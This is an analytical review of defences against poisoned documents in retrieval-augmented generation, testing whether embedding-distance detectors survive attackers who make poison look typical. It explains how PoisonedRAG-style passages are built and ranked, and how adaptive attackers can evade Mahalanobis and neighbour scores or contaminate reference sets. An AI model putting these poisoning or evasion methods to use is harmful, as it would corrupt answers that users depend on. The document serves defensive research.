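# Whether distance-based outlier detectors on embeddings still catch poisoned documents when the attacker makes them look typical

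## Retrieval, poisoned documents and distance scores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component fetches when the question arrives. The model can then use current or private information missing from its training data, and developers can update that information by changing the document collection instead of retraining the model. However, anyone who can write to the collection can influence the answers. Many collections draw on Wikipedia, news sites and web pages, where outsiders can edit or publish. A poisoned document is one that an attacker plants in the collection to change the answers to chosen questions.

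Several proposed defences try to detect poisoned documents by examining the numerical vectors that the search component assigns to texts. They use a set of clean documents to learn where ordinary vectors lie, then flag any document whose vector is too far from them. An attacker who knows about such a defence can try to write poisoned documents whose vectors look ordinary. How much protection then remains depends first on how retrieval works.

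### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A RAG system consists of a document collection, a retriever and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts long documents into pieces. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) used pieces of 512 and 768 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A neural network called an encoder then converts each piece into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. From here on, "document" means one of these pieces.

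Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out what happens next. A user submits a query, and the encoder turns it into a vector as well. The retriever compares this vector with the stored document vectors and returns the k most similar documents, the retrieved set. The system joins those documents to the query, and the generator writes its answer from the combined text. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, compress the procedure into two lines:

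R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the query, D the collection, E the encoder, σ the similarity function, F the generator, P the instruction prompt and y the answer. Some retrievers use separate encoders for queries and documents.

The similarity function is usually the inner product or the cosine. The inner product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: q·d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … . The cosine divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count: cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖). For a query at (1, 0) and documents at (0.8, 0.6) and (2, 2), the inner products are 0.8 and 2 but the cosines are 0.80 and 0.71, so the two functions rank the documents in opposite orders. An attacker can therefore raise a document's rank in an inner-product retriever through the length of its vector as well as its direction.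 Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against 7 defences and found inner-product retrieval more vulnerable than cosine retrieval, which they attribute to the extra freedom it gives the attacker's optimisation.

If every vector has length one, the dot product and cosine similarity are equal, and both determine the distance between q and d, because ‖q − d‖² = 2 − 2(q·d). A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63. The retriever therefore selects the documents closest to the query's embedding. A distance-based detector measures how far the same documents are from other points, such as the centre of the clean documents or their own nearest neighbours.

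### What a poisoned document has to achieve

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, illustrate the attack with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The clean collection holds a passage naming Sam Altman, and the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook". The attacker's passage has to meet two requirements, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It must rank in the top k so that the generator receives it, and it must then lead the generator to answer "Tim Cook". A passage that only repeats the question would rank high but wouldn't lead the generator to name Cook, and a false report about Cook has no effect if it ranks below the top k.

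Their attack, also called PoisonedRAG, builds each passage from two parts. The first, the payload, produces the false answer. The attacker gives GPT-4 the question and the desired answer and asks for a text of about 30 words that would lead a model to give that answer. In the example, GPT-4 wrote a short news-like item about Cook moving from Apple to OpenAI in 2024. The attacker tests the text on a language model and tries again if it fails, which took between one and three attempts on average. The second part gets the passage retrieved. An attacker without access to the retriever puts the target question in front of the payload, reasoning that no text resembles a question more than the question itself. An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can start from the question and swap words to raise the similarity further.

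Zou and colleagues also tested the question and the payload separately. They planted five passages per question, set k, the number of passages retrieved, to 5, and measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that got the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a benchmark with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, passages containing only the question filled every place in the retrieved set but succeeded for only 3% of questions. Payloads alone took 48% of the places and succeeded for 69%, while the two together took 96% and succeeded for 97%. Adding the question to the payload raised success from 57% to 91% on MS MARCO, which is built from web pages. On HotpotQA, the payload alone took 99% of the places and succeeded for every question, presumably because it already named the same people and things as the question.

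Later tests of the attack's strength gave more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues measured 62% success on Natural Questions, using a language model to judge the answers instead of the string matching that Zou and colleagues had used. Success fell to 11% when they added more texts containing the correct answers to the collection. Clean texts took about half the places that poisoned texts had held in the retrieved set, and the generator could read correct answers alongside the false ones. Pereira and colleagues studied the attack's two stages separately across 432 system configurations with newer generators. Whether poison was retrieved depended mostly on the type of retriever, the dataset and the number of documents fetched. Whether it then changed the answer depended more on the generator and on how many clean and poisoned databases the system searched. A low success rate can therefore come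 from either stage, and is weak evidence about a detector unless the experimenter measures both. The number of poisoned passages also matters, although an attacker can manage with very few. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single text per query.

PoisonedRAG has become the usual test for defences. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations, most of which used PoisonedRAG or passages made the same way. In at least eight, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. Five others had a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length, and for six the published material did not show whether there was a giveaway. Part of the confusion comes from the PoisonedRAG release, because its code puts the question in front of each passage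 while the accompanying archive stores only the payloads, without the question. Two teams that both report using PoisonedRAG may therefore have tested different texts.

The question prefix matters for any detector that works on embeddings. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack that omits the question, notes that passages sharing a question cluster tightly near that question's embedding, and that existing defences look for such clusters. Attackers often don't need the prefix. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the original Natural Questions passages and changed nothing else, 93% of the passages still reached the retrieved set for their question. RAGuard, a filter that checks how predictable a text is and how similar it is to the query, let through 19% of the passages before the deletion and 76% after it. A detector that does well against unmodified PoisonedRAG may therefore only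 be recognising the copied question.

PoisonedRAG is not designed to evade detection. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. Kumar and Sahaym assume, as is customary in security research, that the attacker knows the algorithm and its thresholds. Arzanipour and colleagues also distinguish access to the models from knowledge of the documents. Knowing the documents helps an attacker imitate clean text, and anyone can read them if the collection is taken from Wikipedia.

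### Where a detector can stand

A defender can inspect documents before the system indexes them, after the retriever selects them, or while the generator uses them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence with a separate check at each stage, so a poisoned document has to pass all three.

*CleanBase* (2026) describes a detector that checks the whole document collection. It gives each document a 768-dimensional embedding and links it to the most similar documents. Poisoned documents written for the same question formed tight clusters, while clean ones were more scattered. This check runs offline and covers every document, but it has to work without knowing which questions users will ask. *GuardRAG* (2026) places its detector between retrieval and generation, where it compares the retrieved documents with one another. The defender then knows the query and has only a handful of documents to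 examine, but has to repeat the check for every query. Running time varies widely between methods. On one desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 0.4 milliseconds per query for a distance score based on covariances and more than 7 seconds for a method that searches the documents for contradictions.

Detectors at the generator use a different kind of evidence. D-SCAN, the detector in *When Context Bites* (2026), uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. A simple classifier checks these weights for the pattern that a poisoned document leaves. Other methods start from a finished answer and trace it back to the documents responsible, a stage that Tran and colleagues call traceback, so a false answer may reach the user before they run.

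Defenders turned to embeddings partly because simpler filters had failed. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the poisoned collection, but the attack succeeded as often as before because GPT-4 words each payload differently. They also tried to flag awkward text by measuring how poorly a language model predicts it, but the poisoned passages read much like clean ones. Differently worded passages with the same message still get similar embeddings, and a distance score can use that similarity.

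### Distances in the embedding space

The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from a document's embedding x to the centre μ of the clean documents, which is the average of their embeddings:

d(x) = ‖x − μ‖ = √[(x₁ − μ₁)² + (x₂ − μ₂)² + …]

This treats all directions alike. Clean embeddings usually spread much further in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be normal along one axis and extraordinary along another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix C, which records how much the clean embeddings vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together:

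d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)]

When the coordinates vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance.

A third score uses the distance from x to its m-th nearest neighbour among the clean documents, instead of its distance to the centre. The rank is written m because k already stands for the size of the retrieved set. A document gets a high score if fewer than m clean documents are nearby, wherever it is in the space.

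A small example in two dimensions shows how the three scores can differ. Suppose five clean documents have embeddings at (0, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their centre is (0, 0), their sample standard deviations are 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the covariance is zero. Three poisoned documents A, B and C lie at (4, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 0). The defender sets m = 2, leaves each clean document out of its own list of neighbours, and flags any document that scores higher than every clean one.

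| Document | Euclidean distance to the centre | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the second neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean score | 3.16 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| A at (4, 0) | 4.00, flagged | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| B at (0, 3) | 3.00 | 3.00, flagged | 3.61, flagged |
| C at (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.80 |

Document A is the furthest from the centre, but only the Euclidean score flags it, because it lies along the axis on which clean documents vary most and has two of them close by. Document B is nearer to the centre, so the Euclidean score doesn't flag it, but the other two scores do because clean documents hardly vary in its direction. Document C sits among the clean documents and isn't flagged by any of the scores, so an adaptive attacker wants every poisoned document to be like it.

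The neighbour distance can also be large when both of the others are small. If a poisoned document replaces the clean one at (0, 0), the centre stays where it was, so the poisoned document's Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are zero, the most typical values possible. Its nearest clean neighbours, however, are 3.16 away. Collections that cover several topics can have gaps like this between their clusters, and a single centre may well fall into one.

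Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. For 768 dimensions, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted unless the clean sample contains more documents than dimensions. Kumar and Sahaym had this problem in an early version of their tests, when a covariance-based detector fitted on 199 clean documents with 384-dimensional embeddings flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents. The figure fell to 3.5% after they enlarged the sample and corrected a separate error in how they set the threshold.

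Studies of distance scores often compare them with isolation forest, an outlier method that uses no distances. The algorithm picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats this on each part until every point stands alone. These cuts form a tree. The algorithm builds many trees and averages the number of cuts needed to isolate each point, which is low for outliers. In the example, one cut on the second axis anywhere between 1 and 3 separates B from all five clean documents, but C needs at least two cuts because it has clean documents on either side. The method avoids inverting a matrix, but it too depends on poisoned documents being unusual in some coordinate.

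### Thresholds, error rates and base rates

The defender sets a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the detector fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually raises the miss rate. In the table, each threshold is set at the highest clean score, so the false-positive rate is zero on those five documents, and each score has a miss rate of two thirds.

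Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of poison caught against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The example has 15 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document. The poisoned document has the higher Euclidean score in seven of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.47. The Mahalanobis distance also scores the poisoned document higher in seven pairs, so its AUROC is the same, although the two scores flag different documents.

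A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost all poisoned documents at the threshold in use. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as clean ones, then ran a classifier they had trained themselves. Its AUROC was 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. Most of these passages still scored higher than most clean ones, but the padding had lowered their scores below the threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, but only a defender who notices the shift in scores would know to do this. Of the 21 evaluations in their survey, 12 report no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers cannot tell what share of clean documents the detector wrongly flags.

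The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how rare poison is, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 190 poisoned ones, roughly the proportion that results from planting five passages for each of PoisonedRAG's 100 target questions in the Natural Questions collection. A detector with a 5% miss rate catches about 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is also 5%, it flags about 50,000 of the 999,810 clean documents as well, so about 0.4% of its flags are correct. Deleting everything flagged would remove about a twentieth of the collection, and having people check the flags would mean reading about 280 documents for each poisoned one found.

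The detector in this calculation is good by the usual standard, since any detector with those two error rates has an AUROC above 0.90. For half its flags to be correct at the same miss rate, its false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.018%, or one clean document in 5,500. Zou and colleagues actually attacked ten questions at a time, which makes poisoned documents ten times rarer than in this calculation and cuts the share of correct flags to about 0.04%.

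*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports the same effect in a different task, deciding whether a document was in a language model's training data. Its score had an AUROC of 0.767 and found 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of the documents examined were from the training data, 0.8% of the flags would be correct.

Poisoned documents are much more common among the results retrieved for a targeted query than in the collection as a whole. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five documents aimed at one query made up between 0.10% and 0.14% of the collection. On a collection of scientific abstracts, they cut nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.465 to 0.183 for that kind of query. About 2% of the documents in Kumar and Sahaym's collections were poisoned,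 compared with between 9% and 75% of those retrieved for their target questions. If five of ten retrieved documents are poisoned, about 95% of the flags from a detector with 5% error rates are correct. But most queries in ordinary use are not targeted, so every flag on them is wrong, and with ten documents per query the same detector removes an average of one clean document for every two queries.

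## The clean-distribution assumption and the detectors that rest on it

All the distance scores described above depend on a reference set of documents that the defender presumes clean. They also assume that the reference set is in fact clean, that new clean documents resemble it, and that poisoned documents do not. Any one of these premises, which together make up the clean-distribution assumption, can fail while the other two hold.

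### Three premises and what breaks them

A reference set may already contain poison. Someone who builds one from Wikipedia articles cannot easily tell whether an attacker edited some of them before the download. In the two-dimensional example above, the neighbour score flagged document B at (0, 3) because it was 3.61 from its second-nearest clean neighbour. If the attacker had already put two documents in the reference set at about the same position, the distance to B's second-nearest neighbour would be close to zero and B would pass. Scores based on averages have a similar weakness. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* warns that scoring by mean and variance fails on a heavily poisoned index, because extreme outliers distort both.

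New clean documents may differ from the reference set when a collection adds a new subject. Suppose a hospital fits its detector on cardiology leaflets and then adds its first leaflets on dentistry. Their embeddings will probably lie away from the reference set, and one could have the same embedding as B, (0, 3). The detector would then give that leaflet and B the same score, so no threshold could pass the leaflet and stop B.

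Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, measured how badly a threshold can fail when the subject changes. MEMSAD protects the long-term memory of AI agents, which store notes and later retrieve them by embedding. It flags a new entry that is unusually similar to a sample of past queries, using a threshold set from the scores of clean entries. In the setting for one attack, the filter wrongly flagged 9% of clean entries when all the sample queries came from the right domain, 37% when half did, and 97% when none did. For the other two attacks, the AUROC stayed at 0.91 and 0.82, so the scores still ranked entries as well as before and only the threshold was wrong. Gowda changed the queries instead of the documents, and most of the entries were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to a document collection.

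A poisoned document lies inside the clean pattern if the attacker imitates clean text well enough. For example, an attacker could copy one of the hospital's own leaflets on a heart drug and change only the dose. The copy would share almost all its words with the original, so their embeddings would probably be very close. In the earlier example, document C at (1.5, 0) lay inside the clean pattern and passed all three scores.

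Poisoned documents sometimes look typical because the collection already contains similar language. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted documents with instructions for bypassing logins, extracting data and overriding a model's instructions, then scored every document by its cosine distance from the centre of the collection. Thornton measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of poison caught. The best F1 was 0.182 among Wikipedia articles and 0.014 among posts from a security forum, where words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common. The tests had only nine trials per collection, and Thornton calls them exploratory. Both values are low partly because poison was rare, but rarity does not explain why the forum did worse, since the Wikipedia collection was the larger of the two.

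Poison can even look more typical than clean text. Gowda also tried the Mahalanobis distance on agent memory, and its AUROC against the three attacks was 0.42, 0.69 and 0.45, so it did worse than chance against two of them. None of these attackers was trying to lower the Mahalanobis distance.

### Poison made by joining a question to a target text

Much of the case for expecting poisoned documents to lie outside the pattern of clean documents comes from *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), which mainly studies medical question answering. The attacker picks a question that users are likely to ask and appends a target text, which can be anything the attacker wants the system to fetch, even if it is unrelated to the question. Xian,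 Zhang and colleagues used invented personal details, invented diagnoses and passages written for PoisonedRAG, so a poisoned document might be an exam question about chest pain followed by a student's phone number.

The tests covered 225 combinations of five kinds of target text, five sets of medical questions, three collections and three encoders. Depending on the combination, the poisoned document ranked in the top two for its question 58% to 100% of the time. The attack copies the question, as the simple version of PoisonedRAG does, but in PoisonedRAG the added text is about the question.

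Xian and colleagues explain the high ranks by a regularity that they call orthogonal augmentation. Write q for the question, p for the target text and q ⊕ p for the two joined together. If the embeddings of q and p are nearly perpendicular, then

E(q ⊕ p) ≈ E(q) + v, with E(q)·v ≈ 0

In words, adding the target text moves the embedding at right angles to the question. Taking the inner product of both sides with E(q) gives

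E(q)·E(q ⊕ p) ≈ E(q)·E(q) + E(q)·v ≈ E(q)·E(q)

The poisoned document therefore has about the same inner product with the question as the question has with itself. To check this, they joined medical questions to three sets of other texts and measured the angle between v and E(q). The angle was 92 to 99 degrees for Contriever, a general-purpose encoder, and 96 to 99 degrees for MedCPT, a biomedical encoder. With Contriever, the angle was closer to 90 degrees when the added text was less similar to the question.

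The derivation holds for inner-product retrieval. Under cosine similarity, the sideways shift lowers the score because it turns the vector away from the question. If v is as long as E(q), the inner product is unchanged, but the angle to the question grows to 45 degrees and the cosine drops to 0.71.

A poisoned document 45 degrees from the question would often still outrank clean documents, because they are not very close to the question either. Xian and colleagues took the five best-matching textbook passages for each question and measured their angles to it. With Contriever, the average angles were between 69 and 72 degrees, a cosine of about 0.34, and the inner products were between 15% and 28% of the question's inner product with itself. A document at 45 degrees would easily outrank such passages. With MedCPT, however, the clean passages were only 41 to 53 degrees from the question, so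 some could outrank the poisoned document.

Xian and colleagues infer from these angles that poison should be detectable. They reason that poisoned documents stay near the question while clean ones are roughly perpendicular to it, so poisoned and clean documents should be roughly perpendicular to each other. The inference is loose, because an angle of 70 degrees is 20 degrees short of a right angle, and the MedCPT angles are even further from one, although the detector worked about as well with MedCPT. Clean documents on different questions also point in different directions, so a large angle to other documents isn't unusual in itself. Detection depends on how far a document lies from the clean ones relative to their own spread, which Xian and colleagues measure with the Mahalanobis distance.

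### The shrunken covariance matrix

Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance with an altered covariance matrix:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S)/d) I

Here μ is the average embedding of the reference set, S its sample covariance matrix, d the number of dimensions and I the identity matrix. Tr(S) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so Tr(S)/d is the average variance. The defender chooses β between 0 and 1. This method, called shrinkage, pulls the variance in every direction towards the average.

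The covariance matrix has no inverse when the sample is too small, and even a somewhat larger sample underestimates the smallest variances. The formula divides by these variances, so chance errors in a few directions can dominate the score. Shrinkage replaces each variance λ with (1 − β)λ plus β times the average variance. No variance can then fall below β times the average, so the inverse always exists.

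In the two-dimensional example the variances were 9 and 1, with an average of 5. With β = 0.2 they become 8.2 and 1.8. Document B's distance falls from 3.00 to 2.24 and document A's rises from 1.33 to 1.40, while the highest clean distance falls from 1.41 to 1.29. The score now flags A as well as B. At β = 1 both variances equal the average, so the score ranks documents exactly as Euclidean distance does and misses B. For samples with fewer points than dimensions, *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) proposes the blunter remedy of replacing the covariance matrix with the identity matrix or keeping only its diagonal. Either choice discards all information about how coordinates vary together.

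The reference set in Xian and colleagues' defence consists of clean documents associated with the questions the defender wants to protect, so the defender has to guess which questions an attacker might target. Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in that set. With MedCPT and SPECTER, an encoder for scientific text, the detector caught over 98% of the poisoned documents, while a simpler filter based only on the length of the embedding vector caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both methods caught over 95%, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones. Filtering by Mahalanobis score also removed over 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

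How well the vector-length filter works depends heavily on the encoder. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested such a filter with DPR, another common retriever, against three attacks on three datasets. It removed at most 2% of the poisoned documents in eight of the nine tests and 13% in the other.

Xian and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the detector's score, either in their main experiments or in their appendix. In the closest test, GPT-4 rephrased the users' questions so that they no longer matched the copies inside the poisoned documents word for word. A poisoned document still reached the top two for 52% to 98% of the rephrased questions. This shows that the attack doesn't need the user's exact wording, but the poisoned documents were still questions with other text attached, and nobody had altered them to lower their scores.

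Xian and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for clean documents outside the reference set. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile puts 5% of the reference documents above it by construction, which is weak evidence of the rate for documents that the detector has not been fitted on. The clean documents in their tests were passages from textbooks, clinical summaries and research abstracts, while every poisoned one began with an exam or research question and then usually changed the subject. The detector may have been recognising that format. Running it on clean documents that also begin with a question, such as posts from a medical forum, would help to show whether it was.

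### Distances between summaries

*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) applies a distance score one stage later. The defender asks the generator to summarise the retrieved documents and examines the summary instead of the documents. Because the instruction to summarise is always the same, the defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting.

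The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA with PoisonedRAG's passages. For each question, Levi drew up to ten combinations of five clean documents, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each combination, and converted the summaries into 768-dimensional embeddings, which formed the reference set. Levi computed their centre, the distance of each summary from it, and the mean and standard deviation of those distances. Levi then replaced the clean documents with poisoned passages one at a time until more than half of the five were poisoned. The new summary counted as an outlier if its distance from the centre failed Grubbs' test at α = 0.1. For ten values, the usual critical value at that level is 2.18 standard deviations from the mean.

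Levi ran the same test on two other quantities: the activations in the generator's last layer, and TokenSAR, which measures how uncertain the model was about the words it wrote. All three together missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned combinations (19.5%), while the embedding distance alone missed 524 (21%). TokenSAR alone caught every combination that either of the others caught, so the distance added nothing in this experiment. The three together still missed 486 when the real question replaced the summary instruction.

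These miss rates are for an attacker who did not try to evade the test. Levi calls the study preliminary and leaves false positives to later work, because ten reference combinations per question are too few to measure them. Levi also did not swap in unfamiliar clean documents to see how often those would fail the test. That comparison would help to interpret the catches, because replacing one of five documents changes the summary whether or not the new document is poisoned.

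### Why reference documents look too normal

A small reference set also creates false alarms for another reason, unrelated to subject matter. The defender computes the centre from the reference documents and then measures how far those same documents are from it. Each reference document has pulled the centre slightly towards itself, so a new clean document, which wasn't used to compute the centre, lies further away on average.

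The size of the effect is easy to work out for one coordinate. Let the reference set contain N independent values with variance σ², and let x̄ be their mean. A reference value xᵢ makes up 1/N of that mean, so its deviation is

xᵢ − x̄ = (1 − 1/N) xᵢ − (sum of the other values)/N

A reference value's deviation from the mean x̄ of all N reference values has variance σ²[(1 − 1/N)² + (N − 1)/N²] = σ²(1 − 1/N). A new clean value y is independent of x̄, so their variances add and the deviation y − x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/N). With ten reference values, the average squared distances are 0.9σ² for a reference value and 1.1σ² for a new one, which is about 22% larger. In many dimensions, this puts a new document about 11% further from the centre than the reference documents.

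With a single coordinate, the ratio of 0.9 to 1.1 would go unnoticed because the distances vary much more than that. In many dimensions, the squared distance is a sum over all the coordinates, so the random variation largely averages out while the ratio remains. The table shows the effect for ten reference documents and a threshold 2.18 standard deviations above their mean distance, assuming embeddings are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. The last column is approximate.

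| Number of directions | Standard deviation of squared distances, relative to their mean | New clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 8% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 768 | 5% | 95% |

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which makes them behave as if they had fewer dimensions. If the variances are λ₁, λ₂, …, the equivalent number of directions with equal variance is (Σλ)²/Σλ². For the two-dimensional example, with variances of 9 and 1, this is 100/82, or about 1.2. Embeddings with 768 coordinates might be equivalent to a few dozen such directions or a few hundred, so Levi's distance test could have a false-positive rate anywhere from moderate to very high. Levi's reference summaries also weren't independent, because they came from overlapping sets of documents, so the table can only show the direction of the error.

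The bias grows when the defender also estimates the covariance matrix from the same documents. For normally distributed data, *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact distribution of the squared Mahalanobis distance D of a point in the sample. With N points in p dimensions, N·D/(N − 1)² follows a Beta distribution, which never exceeds 1. D therefore averages p(N − 1)/N and cannot exceed (N − 1)²/N. For 1,000 reference documents in 768 dimensions, the average is 767 and the upper limit is 998.

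The scores of points outside the sample have no such limit. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) gives their distribution for the complex-valued data used in signal processing, which implies an average of Kp/(K − p) for K sample points in p dimensions. This average becomes very large as p approaches K. With the same 1,000 points and 768 dimensions, it is about 3,310, or about 3,340 for real-valued data. Any threshold taken from the reference documents' own scores is below 998, so the detector would flag nearly every new clean document.

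If there are no more documents than dimensions, the reference scores carry no information. *High dimensionality* (2019) explains that one can still compute Mahalanobis distances in the smaller space that the points span, but standardising three points turns them into the same equilateral triangle, whatever their original positions. Larger samples likewise turn into a regular figure whose corners are all equally far from the centre, so every reference document has the same score and the 95th percentile equals the minimum.

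Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible but doesn't remove this bias. With 500 reference documents, 768 dimensions and β = 0.01, a value that Xian and colleagues tested, no reference document can score above about 503. The reference documents span 499 directions. In the other 269, the sample variance is zero, so shrinkage sets it to 1% of the average variance. A new clean document will usually extend slightly into those 269 directions. If just 1% of its squared Euclidean distance from the centre lies there, that part adds about 768 to its score, which is enough for a false alarm.

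In Xian and colleagues' results, detection was 99% for values of β up to 0.01 and fell to between 95% and 98% at β = 0.2. They reasonably attribute the decline to the loss of information about the shape of the data. But if the reference set isn't much larger than the number of dimensions, a small β raises the scores of all new documents, clean or poisoned, which could also explain the higher detection rate. Measuring the false alarm rate on new clean documents would distinguish the two explanations.

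Experiments that did measure false alarms found high rates of them, as predicted. The early test by Kumar and Sahaym described above was one, and Gowda's Mahalanobis baseline flagged 96.4% of clean memory entries. Gowda attributes this to the diversity of the entries, but the main evaluation calibrated its thresholds on only 50 samples, so the small-sample bias may have contributed.

The usual remedy is to keep some clean documents out of the reference set and set the threshold from their scores. A defender with too few documents for that can hold out each one in turn and score it with a detector fitted to the rest. The test in *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) instead adds the new point to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance matrix, and compares the point's distance with a cut-off from the Beta distribution. This removes the asymmetry because a new clean point's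 distance then follows the same distribution as the others', provided that the data are normally distributed and there are more points than dimensions. None of these corrections helps with the dentistry leaflets, since documents held out from a cardiology collection are also about cardiology.

### Local distances and similarity graphs

A single centre and covariance matrix poorly describe a collection that covers several subjects. The local Mahalanobis distance computes both from a document's neighbourhood instead, so it compares a cardiology leaflet mainly with other cardiology leaflets. Each estimate then uses a much smaller sample. Fifty neighbours in 768 dimensions do not give an invertible covariance matrix, so the defender again has to shrink it or use only its diagonal.

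Another option, spectral analysis, looks at how the retrieved documents relate to one another. The defender treats each document as a node in a graph, weights each link by the similarity of the two documents it connects, and uses the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix to find groups that are more closely connected than the rest.

The two methods work best against different attacks. On Natural Questions with Contriever embeddings, spectral analysis did best against PoisonedRAG, with an AUROC of 0.80. Local Mahalanobis distance did best against PoisonCraft, an attack that optimises its text for retrieval, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Natural Questions and 0.80 on HotpotQA. The difference is probably because PoisonedRAG's passages cluster tightly, as *CleanBase* describes. Five passages written for one question are each other's nearest neighbours, so they look normal in a local estimate, but the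 same closeness makes them stand out in a graph.

An AUROC of 0.80 is far below the near-perfect separation in Xian and colleagues' medical tests, even though both evaluations included PoisonedRAG and neither used an attacker who adapted to the detector. Evidently, results for one collection, reference set and encoder cannot be assumed to hold for another without a new test.

Outlier methods also did poorly compared with text classifiers. Källman and Sjödahl (2026), in *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, tested isolation forest and HDBSCAN, a method that groups points by density, on documents from Swedish public bodies. The poison consisted of hidden instructions and hate speech. Running text classifiers on every document gave the best F1, 0.592 for hidden instructions in government documents. Using the outlier methods first to narrow the candidates saved time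 but lowered detection performance.

### When poison and relevant documents are neighbours

Kim and colleagues object to judging documents by their embeddings alone. Poisoned documents have to lie close to the target question, or the retriever won't return them, but the clean documents that answer the question lie close to it too. A detector that uses only positions therefore risks passing the poison and discarding the documents with the correct answer. As evidence, they plot 100 questions, each with its five most relevant clean and five most relevant poisoned documents, and find that the poison lies close to its target questions.

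The plot is weaker evidence than the argument. It reduces Contriever's 768 dimensions to the two in which the data vary most, and points that overlap there may be well separated in the other 766. The plot also leaves out the directions in which clean documents vary least, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. Xian and colleagues found this kind of separation. A poisoned document can be at least as close to the question as the relevant clean ones and still lie in an unusual direction from it.

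The objection identifies the errors that matter most. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate across a whole collection might flag a much larger share of the few documents that answer a given question, for instance if the reference set has little on that subject. Losing those documents harms the answer even when the detector also removes the poison. To rule this out, an experimenter has to report false positives separately for the clean documents the retriever would have returned, and neither Xian and colleagues nor Levi did so.

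## Contaminated reference data and the breakdown point

If an attacker has planted documents in the reference set, the centre from which a detector measures distance, the covariance matrix and the threshold all depend partly on those documents. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of how far bad data can shift an estimate and which estimates resist it. Its results show how far a defender can relax the first premise of the clean-distribution assumption, that the reference set is clean.

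### Models of contamination

The contamination fraction ε is the share of a sample that the attacker controls. Huber's contamination model, from 1964, mixes two distributions:

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

Here X is the distribution of clean data and N is any distribution the attacker chooses. Each document in the sample comes from X with probability 1 − ε and from N with probability ε. The attacker can add bad documents but cannot remove clean ones, and must choose N without seeing the clean documents in the sample.

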